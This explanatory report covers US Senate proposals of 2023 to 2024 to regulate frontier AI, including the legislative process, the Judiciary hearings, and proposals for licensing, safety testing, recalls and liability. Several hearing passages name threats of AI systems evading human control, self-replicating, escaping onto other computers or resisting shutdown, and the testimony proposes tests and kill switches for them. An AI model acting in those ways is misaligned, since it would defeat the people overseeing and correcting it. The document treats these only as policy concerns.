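# Bipartisan Senate proposals to oversee frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

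## How a Senate proposal becomes law, and what senators meant by frontier AI

In 2023 and 2024, two bipartisan groups of US senators proposed federal oversight of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a framework in September 2023 that combined licences for AI developers, an independent oversight body and legal liability for harm. Mitt Romney, a Republican from Utah, led a second group, which published a narrower framework in April 2024 and introduced a bill that December. Neither proposal reached a vote before that Congress ended in January 2025.

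Senators took up the subject in the months after OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the signatories included the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, all of whom testified to the Senate by the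 end of July. Many senators also regretted how little Congress had done about social media. "We failed to seize that moment," Blumenthal said as he opened a hearing on 16 May, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He blamed that failure for toxic content and the exploitation of children online. Hawley said at the same hearing that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached the public's attention.

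### From hearing to statute

A hearing is often the first formal step, though no rule requires one. A committee invites witnesses, who speak briefly and submit longer written statements, and its members then take turns questioning them. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, notes in *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) that members also use hearings to draw attention to an issue among colleagues, the public and the press.

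Both groups of senators first published their ideas as frameworks, which are outlines of what a law should contain. Like a hearing, a framework produces no legal text, so the Senate cannot amend it or vote on it. To go further, senators have to turn the outline into a bill, usually with help from the nonpartisan lawyers in the Senate's Legislative Counsel office. They then hand the text to the clerks on the Senate floor, who give it a number beginning with "S." Other senators may co-sponsor the bill, which shows support but does not advance it.

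The bill then normally goes to the one committee with jurisdiction over the subject that "predominates" in its text. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes this decision day to day. According to Oleszek (2021), in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*, the predominant subject is generally the one the bill addresses at greatest length, but a bill that raises revenue goes to the Finance Committee. Bills are rarely sent to two committees, and doing so ordinarily needs the agreement of the whole Senate. Senators can also skip referral and place a bill directly on the calendar, though Oleszek adds that such a bill would probably still need the relevant committee's support to get any attention on the floor.

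The committee's chair holds most of the power at this stage, because every committee receives far more bills than it can consider and the chair picks which ones go forward. Those bills go to a markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on amendments, then vote on whether to report the bill to the full Senate. Committees seldom hold a markup unless the chair expects a majority to support the bill, so a bill without that support usually stays in committee without being voted down. Subcommittees may hold hearings and work on a bill's text, but only a full committee can report a bill.

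A reported bill joins a calendar of measures that the Senate may take up, and many never leave it. The quickest way off the calendar is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the Senate to take up or pass the bill, and it does so unless someone objects. The slower way is a motion to proceed, which opponents can delay with a filibuster, meaning extended debate or the threat of it. Ending a filibuster requires cloture, in which sixteen senators sign a motion and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If 60 senators agree, the Senate can consider the bill for at most 30 more hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, the Democrats and the independents allied with them held 51 seats, so a contested AI bill needed at least nine Republican votes for cloture.

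In most circumstances, a Senate amendment does not have to concern the subject of the bill it amends, so senators can try to attach an AI proposal to an unrelated bill that has a better chance of passing.

The House of Representatives must pass identical text. Republicans held the House majority in 2023 and 2024, so their leaders largely decided which bills it considered. House leaders can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds vote, or under terms written by the House Rules Committee, in which case a simple majority can pass it. If the two chambers pass different versions, they trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to negotiate a common text. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

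All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Bills survive recesses and the break between the two annual sessions, but they lapse when the last session adjourns for good, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016). Even bills that have passed out of committee must be reintroduced in the new Congress and start again from the beginning, according to Senator Bingaman's office in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010). The 118th Congress opened on 3 January 2023 and adjourned for the last time at 11:45 a.m. on 3 January 2025, fifteen minutes before the 119th convened, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's log for *Friday, January 3, 2025*. Romney's group introduced its bill in the "lame duck" weeks between the November 2024 election and that adjournment, which left almost no time for the steps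 above.

Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, acknowledged that the legislative process was poorly suited to AI. At the May 2023 hearing, he told colleagues that Congress was "not designed for" rapid change and that the Senate's founders had wanted it to slow things down.

### The Judiciary and Commerce committees

The Senate committees with the strongest claims to AI legislation were Judiciary and Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* give the Judiciary Committee jurisdiction over civil and criminal court proceedings, federal courts, civil liberties, copyright and monopolies. A bill about who may sue an AI company, and for what, fits there fairly naturally. The Commerce Committee covers communications, interstate commerce, the regulation of consumer products, technology policy, and "standards and measurement". It also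 oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, according to AIP's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee*.

In the 118th Congress, Durbin chaired Judiciary, and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was its ranking member, meaning he led the committee's minority-party members. Blumenthal chaired Judiciary's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with Hawley as ranking member. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired Commerce, with Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, as ranking member.

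Under this division of labour, Blumenthal and Hawley could hold as many hearings as they liked. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, counted the one on 17 September 2024 as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. But their subcommittee could not report a bill, and a bill that followed their ideas might not even have gone to Judiciary. If a bill devoted forty pages to licensing AI models and five to lawsuits, for example, the whole bill would probably go to Commerce under the predominance test, and Cantwell would decide whether it got a markup. Drafters can influence which committee receives a bill by changing the balance of the text, but only if that changes what the bill mainly does.

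### Frontier models and training compute

In their opening statements in May 2023, Blumenthal, Hawley and Durbin spoke of AI in general and did not use the word "frontier". Blumenthal's list of harms included voice cloning, housing discrimination and the loss of millions of jobs. The narrower idea of frontier AI came largely from researchers and AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a July white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model, such as GPT-4, on broad data, and they or others can adapt it to many tasks.

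The word "could" matters in that definition because many of the safeguards that Anderljung and colleagues recommended apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing tailored disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. They left specialised systems out of the definition, even harmful ones. One group of researchers had used a drug-discovery program to propose more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including some known chemical weapons, but Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such programs better.

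They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation. A company has to know in advance whether a law applies to it, and "could be dangerous" does not tell it. As a first approximation they suggested looking at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

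Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Training takes roughly 6 operations for each parameter on each token. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The estimate for GPT-3 is therefore 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Romney's group set its initial threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times higher.

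A compute threshold is easy to state, and developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training begins, but compute is a poor measure of danger and gets worse with time. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that training algorithms were becoming about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who needed 10²⁶ operations to reach some level of ability could reach it a year later with 4 × 10²⁵, and would fall below an unchanged threshold. But spending on the largest training runs was tripling annually over the same period, which leads more models to cross a fixed threshold whether or not they are still among the best. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to refine the scope over time for such reasons. According to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators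 in May 2023 that he would rather set thresholds by what a model can do, but measuring that requires reliable tests.

The two Senate groups used different criteria for which models to oversee. Blumenthal and Hawley named "sophisticated" general-purpose models, giving GPT-4 as an example, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Romney's group combined its compute figure with a concern that a model might help somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

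### Licences, reviews and lawsuits

Under a licensing regime, a company may not develop or release a covered model without a government licence, which the government can withdraw if the company breaks its conditions. If development requires a licence, the government can stop a training run before it starts, but if only release does, the company remains free to build the model and keep it in-house. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing release and "potentially" development. They described a milder alternative, in which a supervisory authority finds and punishes violations of safety standards without requiring permission in advance, and warned of both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

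Pre-deployment review is a government check of a finished model, with power to forbid its release. It can be part of a licensing regime or stand alone. Either way, somebody has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails at a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one. They conclude that the developer should carry the burden of proof and present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay within limits set by the government. If the government had to prove danger instead, a poorly understood model would be released by default. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do something similar to a safety case.

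Liability applies after harm has occurred, but a company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that incentive depends heavily on who can sue. A private right of action is a provision in a statute that lets individuals sue when they are harmed by violations of it. Without one, enforcement usually falls to a federal agency or government lawyers, and a harmed person whose case the government doesn't pursue has to rely on older law, such as negligence.

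Section 230 is a 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. If one user defames another on a social network, the victim can generally sue the author but not the network. In May 2023, Blumenthal cited the law as a past mistake that Congress should not repeat with AI. It was unclear, and largely remained so, how far the law covers chatbots. It protects a service against claims over information that someone else provided, but a chatbot composes its own answers, though partly from other people's words.

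### Timeline

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- 16 May 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee holds the first of its AI hearings.
- June 2023: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity.
- 25 July 2023: The subcommittee hears Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.
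- September 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley publish their framework for licensing, oversight and liability.
- April 2024: Romney's group publishes its framework on CBRN and cyber risks.
- December 2024: Romney's group introduces its bill.
- 3 January 2025: The 118th Congress adjourns for good, and its unfinished bills lapse.

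## The Judiciary hearings of May and July 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing of 16 May 2023 by playing a recording that imitated his voice. ChatGPT had written the words, and a voice-cloning program trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio. He said it would have been "really frightening" if the recording had contained an endorsement of Vladimir Putin instead.

The three witnesses were Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus. Montgomery was chief privacy and trust officer at IBM, which sells AI systems to other businesses. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and was well known as a critic of current AI. Thirteen senators attended, including four from outside the subcommittee.

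Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a newsletter article that judged Altman's main proposal not ready. Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI*, a law firm's summary, describes a general consensus that government should regulate AI, with differences over how and how far. The witnesses brought three proposals and Graham and Hawley added two more, and the differences were large enough that some of these could not easily go into the same law.

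### Licences, safety reviews and rules for uses

Altman wanted a new federal agency to license the most capable models. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of his opening statement, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities. SiliconANGLE (2023), a technology news site, quoted him asking for "licensing or registration requirements", which is much weaker because an agency can refuse a licence, whereas registration only informs the government that a model exists. In answer to later questions, Altman consistently spoke of licences. He also said that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, partly with outside experts who tried to make it misbehave. He was therefore asking the government to require and check testing that OpenAI said it already did.

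Marcus did not trust the companies to do it. He said OpenAI had promised to work free of any need for financial return, but seven years later was "largely beholden to Microsoft", its biggest backer. He wanted independent scientists to examine a system before its wide release, in something like a clinical trial. Durbin asked which existing agency could handle the risks Marcus had described. Marcus said several agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, could handle parts of them, but the number of risks and the expertise required called for a Cabinet-level organisation.

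He wanted an international body too, arguing that training a large model is so expensive that companies would not want to train a different one for every country's rules. Durbin doubted that an American agency could do much about systems built abroad. Altman answered that the United States had unusual leverage because advanced chips were scarce and it had strong influence over their supply chain. He named the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent.

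Montgomery asked Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". Congress would define which uses were high-risk, and companies would have to assess how their systems performed in those uses, including whether they were biased. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. Her model was the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorted AI systems by risk and banned a few uses. She saw no need for a new agency, because existing regulators had said they could act within their own fields and because waiting for a new one might delay action on present harms.

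Two Democrats pressed her on this. Chris Coons of Delaware said that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Cory Booker of New Jersey pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, including one for emissions and another for road safety, and asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised AI agency as well. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked her to encourage Congress to design one, she said only that Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand new risks. IBM's opposition to an agency was softer than it had sounded an hour earlier, though she never proposed one.

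At the May hearing, Senator Graham told the witnesses that Americans have three established protections against a dangerous product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. AI had no statute of its own, and he was unsure about lawsuits. He compared an AI model to a nuclear power plant, which nobody may build without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman and Marcus agreed that AI needed an agency. Montgomery said "I don't think so", and conceded only that some AI tools might need a licence. Graham replied that he could not understand how anyone would leave perhaps the most transformative technology ever without an agency.

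Graham was most interested in the power to revoke a licence. He argued that a company that could lose its whole business would have a reason to behave, and Altman accepted that an agency should have this power. Graham's argument works even if the agency is poor at testing models in advance, provided it can recognise serious misconduct afterwards, while Altman's version depends much more on the tests.

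### Hawley's case for lawsuits

Hawley argued against an agency late in the hearing, after most of his colleagues had spoken warmly of the idea. He expected the companies to capture it. In regulatory capture, an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, often because the industry supplies its information, its staff and most of the people who pay attention to its work. Hawley thought this had usually happened to federal agencies over the past century. He proposed that Congress instead create a private right of action, so that anyone harmed by generative AI could sue the company in federal court.

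When Graham asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, Altman answered that the question was "beyond my area of legal expertise". He was more confident later, when he asked whether people couldn't sue already. He believed that existing law allowed it in many cases, and said that he would welcome clearer rules. Hawley argued that no federal statute guaranteed a person harmed by ChatGPT the right to sue.

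Marcus objected that lawsuits were too slow, since a case can take ten years, and that the laws plaintiffs would have to rely on were older than the technology. Some harms, such as misinformation spread across a whole population, fit badly into any existing kind of claim. Hawley answered that companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before a court decides one. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he did not think they would be enough on their own.

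Each man had a good argument about a different kind of harm. Lawsuits work well when a chatbot defames somebody, because there is an identifiable victim, a record of what the chatbot wrote and a company that can pay. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, the victims might never learn which model was involved, and the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Beyond that point, the threat of damages gives the developer little extra reason to be careful. But an agency captured by the industry could be worse than none, because companies might cite its approval in court as proof that they had been careful.

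An exchange with John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had already shown how capture might begin. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. "I love my current job," Altman said, and offered to send recommendations of people who were qualified. In 2023 many of the people who understood frontier models worked, or had recently worked, for the companies that built them, and an agency would have had trouble avoiding such recommendations altogether.

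### Three reforms each

Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, intentionally or not. He then asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English, and grew impatient when Montgomery began with transparency and governance.

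| Witness | Reforms proposed to Kennedy |
|---|---|
| Montgomery | Disclosure of training data and of how a model performs; a legal definition of the highest-risk uses; impact assessments for those uses |
| Marcus | A safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines; an agency that monitors products after release and can recall them; public funding for AI safety research |
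| Altman | An agency that licenses work above a certain scale of capabilities and can withdraw the licence; safety standards with specific tests a model must pass before release; audits by independent experts |

Marcus and Altman both described a form of pre-deployment review, but they differed on the burden of proof. Marcus later told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that a company should have to make a safety case, showing that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, before it received a licence. Altman described a list of tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. The agency would presumably have to approve any model that passed all of Altman's tests, whereas under Marcus's scheme it could refuse a company that had not shown enough.

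Marcus and Altman also differed on what should trigger review. Altman's trigger was the power of the model, however few people used it. Marcus spoke of products introduced to 100 million people, so a weak model with a huge audience would need approval, but a very powerful model that its developer used only internally would not.

For his third reform, he wanted the government to fund research on how to build AI systems that understood harm in its full breadth, because regulators could not require a method that did not exist. He told Hirono that nobody knew how to build such a system, and that developers taught models to refuse harmful requests largely by giving them labelled examples.

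### Which models the law would cover

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman to define what a law would regulate. Altman said a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest to set, but he preferred one based on capabilities. Ossoff asked which ones. Altman wanted to send a considered answer later, but when pressed he named two: the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and the ability to help create new biological agents.

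The first test, persuasion, is hard to reconcile with Altman's wish to let start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to use and modify) continue under lighter rules. He had told Hawley earlier that the ability of current models to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns, with a presidential election due in 2024. Marcus had cited an unpublished experiment in which a chatbot with built-in opinions shifted its users' opinions. A licensing test based on persuasion might therefore have covered models already on the market, including fairly small ones, unless the law specified how much persuasion was too much.

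Ossoff then asked whether the law should ban a capability itself or only its use, and Altman said it should ban both. To enforce a ban on a capability, a licensing agency would have to establish what a model could do if somebody tried, rather than wait for somebody to do something wrong.

Hirono doubted that licensing could work, saying she could not imagine a scheme able to regulate anything so vast. She gave the example of a fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested, which had spread widely. Altman suggested that the law should require labels on generated images. Hirono pointed out that labels did not need a licensing scheme, and he agreed. He said licensing was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do in 2023. He did not know how long AGI would take to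 arrive.

Hirono accepted that AGI could cause major harm. She was also dissatisfied with Montgomery's approach of regulating uses of AI, because the same chatbot can write a joke for one person and help the next commit election fraud. A law that regulates uses works best when a company sells a system for a known purpose, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models have no fixed use for a regulator to classify in advance.

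Altman's answer to Hirono also meant that his proposed licence, which would cover future, far more capable models, would not have addressed most of what the other senators had come to discuss. For example, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, said that her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and that it had sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted companies to get songwriters' consent and pay them for the use of their work in training. Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, worried that companies would neglect safety in languages other than English, as he thought social media companies had.

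Even the purpose of a licence was unclear. Blumenthal read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then said that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Asked again, Altman said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong", but he did not mention extinction. An agency meant to prevent extinction would need different staff and tests from one concerned with unemployment, and the testimony gave the senators little help in choosing between them.

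### The dangers of an agency

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress needed to create an agency. Pillsbury lists him with Durbin, Graham and Booker among the senators who backed the idea that day. Welch still asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman worried first that an agency might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them. He also feared that rules would crush small companies and open-source projects, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

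Marcus wanted an agency but warned that it might make the government look busy while changing little, and that the cost of complying might keep small competitors out. This would be regulatory capture even without bribery or much lobbying, because the largest companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot. Altman's proposed exemption for less capable models would reduce this problem, but a start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier would still have to build models too capable to qualify.

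Booker raised the related issue of corporate concentration. Altman expected relatively few companies to build the most advanced models and saw some advantage in that, because the government would have fewer of them to watch. Marcus feared that a small group of companies would shape what people believe, using training data that outsiders could not inspect. Because very few companies can afford to build frontier models, licensing is easier to administer, but each licence holder is more powerful.

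Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still outmaneuver them unless Congress also gave the agencies money and scientists. He said he could think of five failures of government regulation for every success. A lack of expertise would have been especially serious for a licensing agency, which would have had to judge a model for itself before anything had gone wrong, usually while knowing far less about it than the developer did.

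By the end of the hearings, most participants supported some federal regulation and many supported an agency. They had not agreed on whether the agency would approve models or uses, whether a company would have to prove safety or only pass set tests, or whether individuals could also sue. Altman later moved away from his proposal. In May 2025, he asked senators for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

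### The July hearing

The subcommittee returned to the subject on 25 July with witnesses who were far more concerned about catastrophe. Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade on what his written testimony called the problem of control, or how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). The Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists only five senators as present. No witness took IBM's position, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence of wider support for a regulator than it might seem.

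Blumenthal began by saying he had concluded that "we need some kind of regulatory agency". He wanted it to write rules and fund research to develop countermeasures against AI systems that escaped human control or resisted being turned off. He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier, but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

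He then listed rules he thought the two parties were close to agreeing on. Companies doing high-risk AI development would need licences. Outside auditors, or preferably the new agency, would test their systems. The law would restrict some uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and would require companies to disclose when people were dealing with AI and what its limits were. He had adopted much of what Altman and Marcus had asked for in May, and some of what Montgomery had wanted.

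### Amodei's forecast

Amodei divided the risks of AI into short-term risks such as bias and misinformation, medium-term risks from misuse of models that had become good at science, and long-term risks from models that act on their own. He spent his opening statement on the medium-term risks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said that some steps in making one require specialised knowledge that is not available in textbooks or through Google, and that this difficulty helps protect the public.

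Amodei said existing models could already supply some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He said a straightforward extrapolation to the models he expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that they could supply all of them, which would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. Later in the hearing he told senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024. He gave no figures from the study in his spoken testimony, but said Anthropic had briefed government officials, all of whom found the results disquieting.

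His main request was that new models be required to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, with some of the tests run by outside parties and by national security experts in government. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the system, as long as it started soon. He also wanted tighter control of the supply chain for advanced chips and of the models themselves, which criminals or foreign governments might steal from a company's servers.

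Amodei said that the tests were weak. It was hard to find everything a model could do without releasing it widely, and wide release was what created the risk. Without better measurement, he said, a regulator's approval would be a rubber stamp. He therefore asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and for a national computing resource for academic researchers. Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's reported use of graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise, but thought it more important that the law let regulators replace a test once they learned it did not work. He said early aircraft inspectors would have needed the same freedom.

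Evidence from 2025 and early 2026 supports part of his forecast. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tested models on difficult questions about practical virology laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent, while expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. In May 2025, twenty-two months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Both companies said they were acting without proof that their models could give that much help.

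A more direct test, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) by the research organisation Active Site, gave a different result. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted laboratory tasks modelled on those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though those differences could have been due to chance.

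Amodei was about right on when models would have expert-level knowledge. He was apparently too early in expecting them to supply "all the missing pieces", since physical laboratory skills were still an obstacle for beginners in mid-2025. That trial does not show whether the same is true with the stronger models of late 2026, or for people who already have laboratory training. Because Amodei forecast a risk of capability rather than an attack by a certain date, the absence of an attack would not have refuted him. His case for testing holds up better than his date, because companies needed tests to decide when to add safeguards, and no federal law required them to run any.

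### Bengio's four factors and Russell's recalls

Bengio offered the senators a way to think about where a government could intervene. The harm an AI system can do depends, he said, on four factors:

- access, meaning who can use a powerful system and under what duties;
- alignment, meaning how far the system acts as its developers intend and in line with human values;
- raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data;
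- scope of action, meaning what the system can affect, either directly through the internet or indirectly through people.

A training-compute threshold measures only part of the third factor on Bengio's list. A moderately capable model with access to bank accounts and control systems could do more damage than a more capable one that can only answer a few researchers' questions. The list also suggests policies that a licence based on model size would not cover, such as limits on what a system may connect to.

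He thought the quickest remedy was to restrict access to large models. Training one could cost $100 million, but anyone who obtained a finished model could adapt it cheaply, for example into an automated political troll. He told the senators that governments could stop companies from publishing more of these models. He had championed open-source software throughout his career and still thought only a tiny minority of published code was dangerous.

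Amodei agreed about the largest models. He explained that a company running a model on its own servers can monitor its use, alter the model and cut off people who abuse it, but can do none of these things once it has published the model for download. He thought the open models available in 2023 posed limited risks, but worried about how they would develop. The difference between hosted and published models also matters for Marcus's proposal in May for an agency that could recall products. The agency could order a company to switch off a model it hosts, but could not retrieve copies from thousands of private computers.

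Bengio also wanted licences, independent audits and legal liability. He estimated that good regulation and liability rules could reduce the probability of a "rogue AI" by perhaps a factor of 100. He did not explain how he reached that number, so it is best read as an expert's guess that rules would help enormously but leave some danger from people who ignored them. He proposed that secure, non-profit laboratories in several allied countries work on defences against the remaining danger. He wanted several countries involved in case one government stopped being democratic while it held a very powerful system. He also argued that a single American agency would help because it could represent the country abroad and adopt rules for problems that Congress could not foresee.

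Russell supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international one, and he proposed four rules of his own. People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. No algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being. A mandatory kill switch should shut down any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. The government should force companies to withdraw any system that does certain unacceptable things; his examples ranged from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build biological weapons.

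Russell's argument relied mainly on the forced withdrawal. He had seen figures putting investment in companies trying to build AGI at about $10 billion a month, and he said no agency could match their resources. But a company that could not sell its product until it had shown that the fault would never recur would have to spend its own money on understanding how its systems work. Russell said that developers would have "no excuse" if they complained that this was too hard because language models have no notion of truth.

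Taken literally, Russell's rule would have removed every chatbot from the market, because all chatbots at the time invented facts and no developer could have promised that its product would never defame anybody. Marcus had told the May hearing about one that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. The rule is easier to defend for rarer and graver failures, such as a model replicating itself, where a single case would justify taking the system out of use. Russell hoped that developers would eventually build systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, but he thought the science was in its infancy.

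Amodei supported recalls because, he said, a model would probably pass its tests and later turn out to be dangerous at least once, and perhaps repeatedly. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that consumers often ignored recalls, and wanted an agency with real powers to enforce them. Russell cited the US Do Not Call Registry, which lists people whom telemarketers may not call, as an example of weak enforcement. He estimated that companies broke that law hundreds of billions of times a year.

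All three witnesses also nodded when Blumenthal asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as companies in aviation already must. At the time, a company that found something alarming in its own model had no duty to tell anyone.

### An agency and the right to sue

Hawley spent much of the July hearing on a different danger, the power of the companies themselves. He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, and asked what would happen if Google combined a persuasive language model with its search engine. He read out reports that workers in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT were paid $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. He listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. He said the true nightmare was AI in the hands of a few corporations that had become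 governments unto themselves.

In May, Hawley had proposed lawsuits as an alternative to an agency. In July, he did not repeat his attack on agencies, but Blumenthal made the same argument: "Agencies become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate." Blumenthal said AI was too important for that. He wanted both an agency and private rights of action, so that injured people could still go to court if the agency failed them. He asked the witnesses to endorse private rights of action, and they nodded again.

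The combination gave each senator what he cared about most, and they brought it to the subcommittee's next AI hearing, in September. Congress would still have to decide whether a licence from the agency would count in a company's defence if the licensed model hurt somebody. Hawley told the July hearing that rights people cannot enforce in court "don't mean anything", and he pointed to the bill that he and Blumenthal had introduced a few weeks earlier to keep AI companies from claiming immunity under Section 230.

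## The bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Section 230 bill in June 2023, a few weeks after their first hearing and three months before their framework. It was the one part of their programme that quickly became a bill. The U.S. Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) is only two pages long and adds one paragraph and one definition to the 1996 law. Under the new paragraph, Section 230 would no longer limit a civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service". An "interactive computer service" is more or less any website, app or internet provider.

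The bill would have preserved services' protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. Individual users would also have kept their immunity, including when reposting someone else's AI-generated picture, because the new paragraph applies only to providers. In criminal cases, the bill would mainly have affected state charges, since Section 230 has never blocked federal prosecutions.

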